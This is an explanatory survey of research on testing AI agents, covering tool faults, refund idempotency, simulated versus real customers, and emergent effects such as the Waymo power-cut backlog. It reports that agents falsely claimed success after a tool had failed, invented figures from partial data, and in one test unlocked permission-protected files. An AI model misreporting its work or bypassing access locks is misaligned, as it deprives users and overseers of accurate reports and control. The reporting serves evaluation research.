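Kaynar and colleagues found that telling agents never to invent data reduced false answers from 17.3 to 13.7 percent overall. The instruction did not help with partial data, because an agent cannot follow it without noticing that something is missing. Removing the agents' written reasoning raised false answers to 25.6 percent, which suggests that thinking through a result helps.

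They also added a monitor, which combines a stronger model with programs that check whether the figures in an answer match the tools' replies. The monitor reduced false answers to 10.8 percent and raised correct ones from 45.6 to 56.3 percent. It helped much less with partial data, where false answers fell from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. The total of $32,000 matches the rows the agent received, so the agent or monitor would need something else to compare it with, such as the number of rows in the full table, to catch the mistake.

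*Same Error, Different Recovery* describes monitors that flag a faulty tool result with a note on what is wrong and which tools could help. Across four models, these notes raised success on ToolMaze from 10.9 to 28.1 percent. Detecting faults is therefore part of the difficulty, but the agents still failed most tasks with the notes.

In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Babu and Agrawal (2026) studied the software that runs an agent's steps and decides what to do after a failure. In one experiment, they replaced some correct tool results with plausible wrong ones. When no program verified the results, 13.2 to 17.6 percent of completed outputs contained errors that would have gone unnoticed. Adding a verification program reduced that share to zero.

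Neither number is strong evidence about real agents, because a fixed program stood in for the agent in these runs. The researchers injected wrong results at rates of 0, 10, 20 and 30 percent, which average 15 percent, so the rate of silent errors mostly reflects their settings. They also designed both the wrong results and the verifier. In a small test with a live model, the verifier raised success from 29 of 30 runs to 30 of 30.

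The results for other faults are more informative about which response suits which fault. When information was stale, retrying succeeded in 73.1 percent of affected runs, while fetching fresh information and checking it succeeded in all of them. When a data format had changed, retrying succeeded in 62.7 percent, while a response matched to the fault succeeded in 89.6 percent.

An agent can also see a failure and still claim success. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models tasks in which a necessary tool had already failed, and people labelled 3,600 responses. The models falsely reported success in 22.8 percent of responses. An instruction to be open about failures reduced this to 9.3 percent, and a stricter policy, the "structured evidence contract", to 0.8 percent. This problem seems easier to fix than undetected partial data, because the agent already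 has evidence of the failure.

### A refund whose confirmation is lost

Suppose an agent calls a tool to refund a customer £40. The payment service makes the refund, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent gets the same timeout it would get if the request had never reached the service.

A naive retry sends the request again, and the service treats it as new and pays the customer another £40. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes two other mistakes. The agent could assume that the refund succeeded, which leaves the customer unpaid if the request never arrived. Or it could cancel the refund to be safe, which could take £40 from a customer who never received it.

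A safe recovery starts before the first call:

1. The software running the agent creates an identifier for this particular refund and saves it, with the order number and amount, somewhere that will survive a crash.
2. It sends the identifier with the refund request.
3. After a timeout, it asks the payment service whether a refund with that identifier exists. Alternatively, it sends the request again with the same identifier.
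4. The service recognises the identifier and returns the original result without paying twice.
5. If the service offers neither option, the agent tells the customer that the outcome is uncertain and passes the case to someone who can check the payment records.

Engineers call an operation idempotent if repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. The identifier makes the refund idempotent only if the payment service checks it. Trofimov and Novikov argue that if a service offers no way to find out what happened, no procedure the agent follows can both settle the matter and guarantee the right result. A more capable model would not help, because it would still lack the information it needs.

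Many tool descriptions give an agent little information about whether it can safely repeat a call. In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov examined the descriptions of 98,291 tools in the official MCP registry. MCP lets a publisher mark a tool as safe to repeat, but has no standard label for an identifier or a way to look up an earlier request. About 26 percent of the tools had none of the four standard safety labels. Excluding one publisher that supplied 45 percent of the tools, the figure was 47 percent. The researchers did not call any of the tools, so some may have better protection than their labels suggest.

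Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested such protection by replaying actions that language models had proposed earlier, such as updating a support ticket, while losing or delaying the replies. Three simple set-ups, which kept no lasting record that an action had begun, each repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials. A full set-up with saved records, identifiers and a check of the target system repeated none.

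The other 34 trials involved changing the status of a case. The target system allowed this only if the case still had its earlier status, so it rejected the second request. The τ-bench shop has a similar safeguard, which is why Yusuf Rossi's second exchange failed. A refund tool that rejected a second refund for the same order would protect the company in the same way, though the agent would still have to understand the rejection.

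Xu also tested identifiers without checking the target system. This prevented every repeated action, but in all the trials that produced a result, the software could not tell whether the original action had taken effect. The customer would not get £80, but nobody could tell them whether they had got £40. With the full protection, the software handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as with the simplest set-up. Because Xu replayed saved proposals, the experiment tests this surrounding software, not whether a model would choose to check before trying again.

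Some fault tests leave out the case where a tool completes an action but its reply is lost. When MCP-Injector drops a call or returns an explicit error, it does not contact the real tool, and ReliabilityBench also returns its timeout messages without running the tool. The action has not happened in either case, so trying again is safe. An agent could do well on these faults by always repeating a failed call, but in deployment it could pay a customer twice if the first payment went through and only the reply was lost.

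Permission errors are ambiguous in a similar way. Kaynar and colleagues normally stopped agents from changing the permissions on a locked file. When they allowed it, DeepSeek-V4's success on these tasks rose from 9.7 to 81.9 percent. The lock was a fault in this test, so unlocking the file was the right repair. But in a company, a locked file often means that the agent should not read it, and the error message may be the same.

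### When the rules change midway

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses a grid puzzle to test how agents cope with changing and partly hidden rules. The agent collects three pieces of a key and leaves through a door. It sees only the 25 squares around it, some of which may be shown incorrectly, but it can use energy to see further. Certain squares have effects that the instructions do not explain, and hazards can spread.

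Conditions also change during the game. Every 25 steps, a shift in the "weather" can make actions less reliable or more costly. Every 50 steps, the agent may jump to another square. Every 100 steps, the agent's actions change, so a move may fail more often or looking around may cost more. This last change imitates an update to an agent's tools while it is working.

Each model played 50 games on each of three grid sizes. The table shows how many it won.

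| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the strongest models when the study appeared in early 2026, but developers have since released better ones. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka emphasise that the ranking changes with the size of the grid. However, a result near 40 percent over 50 games has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so much of the reordering could be due to chance.

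All the difficulties were present at once, so these results do not show how much harm the changing rules did. Winning games by the GPT and Gemini models lasted between 23 and 85 steps on average, so most probably ended before the agent's own actions changed at step 100. Some losses may also have been bad luck, because the standard grid starts with only two visible pieces of the key. The agent has to get the third from a hidden square or from one of the unexplained squares, which produce a piece at most half the time. The puzzle shows that recent models struggle when many conditions are uncertain at once, but it is weak evidence about how they would handle a refund limit that changes during a conversation.

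### Do the fault rates match real systems?

None of these experiments took its fault rate from measurements of systems in production.

| Study | How often faults or changes occurred | How the researchers chose this |
|---|---|---|
| MCP-Injector | About 88% of faulted runs met at least one | Types and duration from public reports, but not frequency |
| ReliabilityBench | About 15–20% of tool calls | Set by hand |
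| Kaynar and colleagues | A fault planned for every faulted run | Set by design |
| Babu and Agrawal | 0–50% of eligible steps (0–30% for silent errors) | Set by hand |
| Xu | A fault planned for every fault trial | Set by design |
| Pezeshkpour and Hruschka | Changes every 25, 50 and 100 steps | Set by hand |

High fault rates are reasonable in an experiment, because otherwise most runs would contain no faults. But the results then describe what happens once a fault occurs. To estimate how often customers would be harmed, a company needs to multiply those results by its own fault rates. If 2 percent of episodes involved partial data, and agents gave false answers in 38 percent of those, about 1 episode in 130 would end with a false answer for this reason.

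Evidence from less artificial settings suggests that agents recover from many visible errors. *FrontierChallenge* (2026), a test of scientific work, recorded tool errors in 94.2 percent of the successful runs by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and in 80.7 percent of the unsuccessful ones. The typical successful run had 5.6 errors per 100 tool results. Many of these errors may have been the agent's own mistaken commands, which are easier to correct than a failed service. However, even among runs that scored below 50, 61.2 percent ended with a message worded as if the task were complete.

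Testers can also run agents against real services and wait for faults. *Same Error, Different Recovery* gives the example of MCP-Atlas, which uses live tools with real request limits and data format mismatches. Testers then don't have to invent a fault rate, but they can't repeat a fault exactly or make sure that a rare one occurs.

Some of the faults that researchers chose also appear in reports from working systems. *GraphFlow* (2026) describes an automated workflow used in clinics, where nearly all the failures came from outside systems. Staff lacked permission to place orders in certain departments, and patient records were duplicated or deleted. Problems like these last until someone fixes them, so permanent faults do not appear only in public forum reports. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) examined 15 scientific tools and found that many silent failures occurred because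 a tool exposed only part of its underlying data. The sample is too small and selective to give a general rate, but the finding suggests that partial answers, which caused the most false statements in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, also occur in tools that scientists use.

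## How do simulated users differ from real people?

A customer is harder to simulate than a tool timeout. Many tests of customer service agents follow τ-bench and have a language model play the customer. In 2026, two research teams replaced the simulated customer with real people, keeping the tasks and the agent the same, to see what changed.

### 451 people and 31 simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) compares people with language models as the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks. The people were 451 adults in the United States, who each read a customer's instructions, exchanged messages with the agent until the task seemed finished, and filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered every task, which produced 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent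 was GPT-5.2 throughout.

One task was to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, a participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". When the agent asked them to identify the order, they wrote, "I am not sure." The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, finished in three. It gave the name and postcode in a full sentence, then confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one message.

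The same pattern appears across the tasks. The table compares GPT-4o with the participants, counting any message of three words or fewer as short.

| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

When things went wrong, some human participants complained or repeated themselves ("Wrong reservation"), while simulators more often apologised and suggested something else. Simulators also tended to supply details early, and an agent that receives every detail in the first message doesn't have to find out what is missing.

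Simulators erred in different directions. UserLM-8B, a small model trained specifically to imitate users, expressed uncertainty in only 3 percent of turns. It also put nearly twice as many order numbers, email addresses and similar details into each turn as people did.

These figures are approximate because they come from matching words and patterns. The researchers counted angry words and changes of approach anywhere in a conversation, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake.

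### How the fidelity index works

Zhou and colleagues combine their comparisons into the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and is the plain average of six scores. Four of them cover behaviour: the customer's style, the way they release information, the way they handle clarification, and their reactions when something goes wrong. Each behaviour score averages several measures, such as the share of polite turns. If a measure has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

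100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o is polite in 49 percent of turns and humans in 15.3 percent, so its politeness score is 2 × 15.3 / (49 + 15.3) = 0.476, or about 48 out of 100. The score depends on the ratio between the two values. Short turns score only about 7 because their values are 1 percent and 29 percent, and a simulator that was polite in 4.8 percent of turns would score about 48 for politeness, the same as GPT-4o.

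The fifth score measures how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty and find the gap between the two rates in each band. The calibration error is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of tasks in each band, and an error of 0.12 becomes a score of 88. For the sixth score, a language model answers the survey about conversations that people have also rated, and the score falls as its answers move away from theirs.

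DeepSeek-V3.1 did best, with an average of 76.0 across its six scores (45.1, 86.6, 74.5, 87.6, 88.1 and 74.3). People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared the three groups of participants with one another, which makes 92.7 a more realistic ceiling than 100.

A single average can be a poor guide to which simulator to use. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 overall but had a calibration error of 0.172. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.9, but its calibration error of 0.086 was close to the 0.081 measured between groups of people. A developer who wants to estimate an agent's success rate might therefore do better with Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though it sounds less like a customer.

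Outside the GPT family, more capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Developers train these models to be helpful assistants, which makes them an odd fit for the role of an impatient customer.

### Why agents succeed more often with simulators

The agent completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 percent with the most favourable. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" because they volunteer information, put up with errors and rarely get frustrated.

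This probably explains much of the lower score, but participants can also lower it by playing the customer badly. Real customers forget things too, but not usually what they came for, whereas a participant may forget an item in the written instructions. τ-bench scores the agent against those instructions, so the agent then fails the task even though it did everything the participant asked.

In the other study that compares simulated users with people, Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with a simulated user, matched for difficulty. They blamed the user alone for 62.2 percent of the failures with people and 40 percent of those with the simulator. Some of these user errors, such as ambiguous or half-answered questions, are what an agent should learn to handle. Others may have happened because the participants were paid to work through someone else's shopping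 list.

Simulated users sometimes break their instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026), which scores the simulated user separately from the agent on τ-bench tasks, found that the user had done so in nearly a quarter of successful episodes. An agent can therefore pass a test in which the user did not behave as the test's designers intended.

The Carnegie Mellon researchers also kept only the conversations that passed a quality check by GPT-5. In a trial on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted, so the filter may have removed some clumsy but genuine behaviour. If so, the gap between people and simulators could be wider than the published one.

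### When the reward and the user disagree

Zhou and colleagues used the survey to compare τ-bench's automatic reward with participants' own opinions. Participants judged the task successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that earned a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 percent of those that earned a reward of 1. Since 63.6 percent of conversations earned a reward of 1, participants' judgments differed from the reward in nearly half of all conversations.

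Neither verdict is always right. Customers can't see the company's database, so they may leave happy after an agent has changed the wrong order. They may also be pleased with a refund that the policy forbids. An agent that correctly refuses a request deserves the reward, but the customer may reasonably say the task failed. In 81 percent of the cases where participants reported that the agent had refused because of a policy and explained why, the reward was 1. Later audits have also found errors in some of τ-bench's tasks and rewards, which would add to the disagreement.

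The reward is an even poorer measure of service quality. Participants rated efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again almost the same whether the reward was 0 or 1. Training on this reward alone would give an agent no incentive to improve any of them.

When GPT-5.1 and people rated the same conversations with agents, GPT-5.1 was more generous on most aspects of the experience. On a three-point question about whether the agent seemed human-like, its average was 1.11 points higher. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task, so developers cannot correct its ratings by subtracting a fixed amount.

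### Dialect, age and country

The people in the Carnegie Mellon study mostly spoke English as their first language and all lived in one country. In January 2026, Seshadri and colleagues published a comparison of simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant attempted four of 18 shop tasks selected from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent.

Before involving any people, the researchers ran all 115 shop tasks with four different models as the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0 percent of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A company could therefore report a gain of almost nine points just by changing the model that plays the customer.

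The most striking difference among participants was in the United States, where the agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of tasks with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

| Age | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English |
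|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |

The gap is widest in the oldest group, though only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 or over took part, compared with about 40 people in each other group. The researchers selected participants by race and dialect together, so the study can't separate the effects of dialect from other differences between the groups.

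The agent chose the right tool but gave it wrong values in 39.0 percent of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2 percent with speakers of Standard American English. This may be because the agent misunderstood what some customers wanted, or because some customers gave it different details.

Young adults had success rates of 46.2 percent in India, 43.5 percent in Kenya and 43.7 percent in Nigeria, but the differences between countries were not statistically significant. A standard simulated user would not have shown this variation, because it produces one success rate for everybody.

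### Can a simulator be too pessimistic?

Tests with simulated users can understate or overstate how well an agent performs with real people. Seshadri and colleagues found that an agent completed none of the hardest tasks with a simulated user, but 30.8 percent of them with people in the United States. On moderately hard tasks, its success rate fell from 60 percent in simulation to 39.0 percent with people.

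The result for the hardest tasks needs careful interpretation. The researchers ran each task five times with a simulated user and classed the tasks that failed every time as the hardest. The simulated success rate in that group is therefore zero by definition, so people could only match it or do better. Some of these tasks were also probably easier than they looked, because an agent that normally completes a task 30 percent of the time still has about a 17 percent chance of failing five times in a row.

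Because the selection included three tasks at each simulated success rate from 0 to 100 percent, the simulated average had to be 50 percent. The agent's actual success rate was 50.6 percent with speakers of Standard American English and more than ten points lower with speakers of African American Vernacular English. On average, the simulator was therefore about right for the first group and too optimistic for the second, with errors in both directions on individual tasks.

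This is compatible with the Carnegie Mellon results, which come from a stronger agent, many more tasks and a wider range of simulators. Zhou and colleagues also found that some simulators made the agent look worse than it did with people. These included all four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human behaviour, such as UserLM-8B. Zhou and colleagues attribute the effect to these models' trouble following complicated instructions, since the models also had fairly low fidelity scores. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) is more favourable to user models trained on real conversations, and says that agents' lower scores with them expose weaknesses that cooperative simulators hide. A low success rate alone can't show which explanation is right, because an agent can fail with either a realistic difficult customer or a confused simulator.

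### Sounding like a customer and deciding like one

τ-bench's participants and simulators share one limitation. Somebody has told them what they want. A person whose instructions are to exchange a keyboard won't decide halfway through that the exchange is too much trouble, but a real customer might.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) distinguishes sounding like a customer (communicative fidelity) from deciding like one (decision fidelity). The data come from a matchmaking company in China, where an AI agent sells the service by text message to parents seeking a partner for an adult child. Of the 2,790 conversations studied, 793 led to a payment.

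Chen's main test used 374 of these conversations, about half with buyers. At up to three points in each one, he gave a language model the customer's profile and the real conversation so far, and asked it to write the customer's next message. Another language model sorted the real and simulated messages into five stages, from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4). Each simulated message followed the same conversation as the real one, so he could compare the two directly.

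Simulated customers were too keen to buy, especially when they stood in for people who never bought. In one case, a real parent wrote "Busy" where the simulated parent asked, "How much?" Simulated messages were on average 0.40 of a stage too keen for non-buyers, compared with 0.09 for customers who eventually bought. Non-buyers were resisting in 25.1 percent of real messages and 13.5 percent of simulated ones. They were considering a purchase in 21.9 percent of real messages and 40.1 percent of simulated ones.

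The small error for buyers overstates how accurate the simulation was, because opposite errors partly cancelled out. Simulated buyers were too keen early in the conversation and not keen enough near the end. They also spent more time considering than real buyers did.

After a sales pitch, 45.3 percent of real customers' replies showed them considering the purchase, compared with 75.2 percent of simulated replies. A sales agent trained on simulated customers could learn to pitch when real customers would be losing interest, because training would reward it for doing so.

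Chen then told the simulator that parents may be uninterested, impatient or unwilling to answer. The average error across all customers shrank from +0.24 to −0.04, but simulated buyers were now 0.19 of a stage too reluctant and non-buyers were still 0.10 too keen. Chen concludes that the prompt taught the simulator to act uninterested, but not which customers should act that way.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Suppose two customers have had exactly the same conversation so far, and then one agrees to pay while the other says they are busy. The simulator receives identical text for both, so it cannot match each reply to the right customer. Even a perfect simulator, which would agree half the time, would seem too keen compared with the customer who declined and too reluctant compared with the one who agreed. Chen found this pattern after changing the prompt. The new prompt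 may have worked better than he acknowledges, although he reports the responses to sales pitches only for the original one.

The evidence of a problem with the original prompt is stronger, because with that prompt the simulated customers were too keen on average. Using a DeepSeek model to play the customers gave similar results, as did using one to sort the messages. But the data come from one company, and Chen did not have people check the labels.

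### Attempts to build a better simulated user

Zhou and colleagues tried to correct the differences they had found with a prompt that told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. They then tested it on 50 tasks.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
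| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns with emotional language | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |

Politeness and the release of information moved closer to the human values, but uncertainty went past them and emotional language became rarer despite the instruction. The fidelity index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The researchers treat this as a small first experiment and do not rule out that prompting could work.

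Seshadri and colleagues also had mixed results. When they asked the simulator to be less polite, its success rates moved closer to those of African American Vernacular English speakers and participants in India and Kenya, but further from those of Standard American English speakers and participants in Nigeria. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and home city improved the match with Indian participants, but the same approach worsened the match with Kenyan participants.

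Prompts can work better when they target a specific cause of unrealistic behaviour. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) studied how users respond when an assistant challenges something they have said. Real people push back more after a challenge, but one GPT-based simulator barely changed its behaviour and tended to repeat its request. It mostly objected when the assistant was factually wrong. Showing it real examples did not help, but a prompt that limited the simulated user's knowledge restored much of the human reaction. This suggests that part of the problem was that the model had more knowledge than the person it was playing.

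The other main approach is to train a model for the role. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on human conversations, including some in which users had explained why they sent each message. The model was also rewarded for 13 realistic habits, such as keeping a preference to itself or gradually changing its requirements. On RealUserSim, a test that compares whole conversations with human ones, the model scored 94.0, against 80.6 for Claude Opus 5.

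Agents trained against this simulator did better than agents trained against GPT-5.5 when both were tested with nine other simulated users. They scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 points against 26.1. This is encouraging because the agents had not trained with any of those users. But all nine were language models, and if they share the new simulator's blind spots, these tests would not reveal them.

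Phan and colleagues also report that current general-purpose models still make τ-bench too easy when they simulate the user. An agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded 82.4 to 84.4 percent of the time with these simulated users, which they compare with 63.6 percent with real people. The Carnegie Mellon team published the same 63.6 percent figure for GPT-5.2. If it is the same measurement, part of the difference reflects a newer agent.

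Testing with people is the way to find out whether better simulators produce better agents. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trains assistants against different simulators and then asks people which assistants they prefer.

### Why keep using simulators?

Zhou and colleagues suggest still using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then giving people a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the ranking holds. Running 165 tasks with people takes hundreds of participants, and a company may want to test a new version of its agent every day. Simulators are fast, and an experimenter can repeat the same conditions for each version.

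A simulator can rank two agents correctly even if it gets their success rates wrong. For example, if it adds ten points to every agent's score, the better agent still comes first. But it may raise some agents' scores more than others'. An agent that is good at drawing information out of vague customers gains little from that skill when the simulated customer volunteers everything. Neither τ-bench study can show how often this changes the ranking, because each tested people with only one agent.

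Simulated users are also hard to check. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as giving them the wrong goal, making them stop early or telling them to approve broken work. Three existing sets of measures each detected only five or six of the faults. Their combined scores even favoured the simulators that approved broken work.

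The researchers' own set of measures detected all ten faults, though they designed the measures and the faults together. They also used the measures to compare six simulators on 351 real work sessions. The simulator that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like the original users, so developers may need different simulators for different purposes.

In Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer*, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam proposes a more direct check for companies with existing customer records, a "hang-up test" that compares simulated customers with real ones from the same product. Developers would check whether simulated customers give up as often as real ones, react to the agent in the same way, and pick the same winner between two versions of it. She recommends separating the results by language and including calls that customers dropped. Tallam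 found no published comparison for any Indian language, although many Indian customers switch languages within a sentence.

### People who try to mislead an agent

Role-playing participants also tell us little about customers who lie. The τ-bench participants wanted to complete the task in their instructions, whereas a fraudster wants something the agent should refuse. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) notes that agent benchmarks rarely measure this kind of failure separately. In *FraudBench* (2026), a test of banking agents, success may mean refusing a request or passing it to a colleague. An agent that refused everyone would get full marks on a test with only dishonest customers, so designers also need honest customers with similar requests. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which simulates a shop, has 2,024 hostile tasks and 828 honest ones, and pairs every hostile task with at least one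 honest counterpart.

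## What happens only when many agents act at once?

In a test like τ-bench, one agent is the only one using the shop's systems, but a working service runs thousands of episodes at once, often with copies of the same agent sharing the same systems. A test of one agent can't show effects that depend on how many others are active or what they do.

Some of these effects come from sharing a limited resource. One agent that queries a stock database ten times per request does no harm, but a thousand of them can slow it down for everyone. Others come from correlated decisions, because copies of an agent tend to respond to the same situation in the same way. If three independent reviewers each miss 10 percent of errors, all three will miss 0.1 percent of errors. Three copies with the same blind spots could all miss as many as 10 percent.

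People who run agents also copy set-ups that seem to work for others, which can spread a habit that helps only while few agents have it. Agents that communicate can divide up work, agree on a plan or pass on a mistake.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had prepared its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

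A Waymo car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to proceed, and waits at the junction for the reply. Waymo added these checks as a precaution during its early deployment and says they worked well in smaller outages. They would probably also have worked well in a test with one car at one traffic light that had lost power. The car would have stopped, perhaps requested confirmation, received a quick answer and driven on.

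During the power cut, many cars sent requests at the same time. According to Waymo's filing to California's regulator (2026), signals began to fail at about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual volume and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions, adding to congestion on already disorderly streets. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it in most areas the next day.

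Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car counted as unable to continue without outside help. More than 96 percent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it does not measure the effect of the confirmation requests alone.

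*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Incidents peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. A stalled car delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency cautions that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut, and that busy staff probably recorded too few incidents.

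Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of the call time on hold. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 and said the surge in requests had also delayed its hotline. The backlog therefore slowed the people trying to get the stalled cars moved.

Self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Law scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so freeing one car may require moving another first, which is difficult for a company that manages each car separately.

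### How a queue of cars forms

Such a backlog can appear suddenly. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road, each car asks for help once an hour, and each request takes an operator 30 seconds. That is 30,000 seconds of work an hour, which keeps about 8 operators busy. The company has 12 on duty to be safe. If a power cut then raises the rate to six requests per car per hour, the work rises to 180,000 seconds an hour, which would keep 50 operators busy.

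Each request takes an operator 30 seconds, so the 12 operators can answer only 24 requests a minute. After each answer, a car drives for ten minutes before it sends another request. Once the queue length is steady, about 240 cars are moving at any moment and the other 760 are standing still. The average stop lasts almost 32 minutes.

The limit in this example is 1.44 requests per car per hour. Waits stay fairly short below that rate, but above it the queue grows until so many cars are waiting that the rest send requests no faster than the operators can answer them. A trial with 20 cars would not reveal the problem, because 20 cars making six requests an hour keep only one operator busy.

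Waymo (2026) reports that in February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per person, compared with 83 in the example. This doesn't show how many staff were on duty during the power cut.

Waymo responded partly by reducing the number of simultaneous requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they ask less often. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert. These changes suit a power cut, but another event that confuses many cars at once could still overload the operators. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. Adding more operators will not help if cars can't reach them.

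Emergent behaviour is not necessarily hard to predict. The arithmetic above is simple, and a simulator could show such a queue before it formed on a real street, but only if it modelled the operators as well as the cars and roads.

### When agents compete for a shared resource

Some agents may have to choose between holding back and taking as much of a shared resource as they can for their own users, whereas Waymo's cars were not trying to get more than their share of the operators' time. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online service that slows down for everyone if too many assistants call it too often. The paper notes that programs collecting training data have already taken some small code-hosting websites offline in this way.

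The experiment uses three games that capture this conflict, each lasting 20 rounds. In the first, each player has one unit, which they can keep or pay into a fund. The fund doubles and is shared equally among all players. If everyone pays in, each player gets 2, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. But a player who pays in gets back only half of their own unit in a group of four, and about 0.03 of it in a group of 64. Each player therefore does better by keeping their unit, whatever the others do, especially in a large group.

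In the second game, the group receives a benefit only if at least half the players contribute. In the third, players harvest a shared stock, such as a forest, that runs out if too many take too much.

Because calling a language model for every move by hundreds of players would be expensive, Willis and colleagues asked three models to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. Half the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group. The models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, produced 9,216 strategies in total.

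Group size mattered even when every strategy was meant to serve the group. In the forest game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four, whatever the mix of selfish and cooperative players. In groups of 64, they reached only about half the possible welfare, even when every player was cooperative. A developer who tested four agents at a time would have missed this drop. The cooperative strategies from Claude and GPT did well in the forest game at every group size.

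Willis and colleagues then simulated imitation among 512 users. In each generation, every user compares their results with those of one randomly chosen user and may copy that user's choice of model and attitude. They are more likely to copy someone who earned more. The table shows average welfare after 2,000 generations, on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible) to 100 percent (the highest).

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Cooperative users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Cooperative users, groups of 64 |
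|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fund | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Contribution threshold | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Forest | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

A likely reason is that some small groups contain only cooperative agents. These groups do very well, so other users copy their members. In groups of 64, an all-cooperative group is very unlikely, and selfish agents usually earn more than the cooperative ones around them.

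The games leave out much of what keeps people cooperating. The agents can't talk, recognise one another or punish anyone, and users care only about their results. The owner of a real online service could limit each user's calls. The experiment has no human players for comparison, so it doesn't show that agents cooperate less than people would. Willis and colleagues present the results as signs of risk, not forecasts.

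### Markets made of agents

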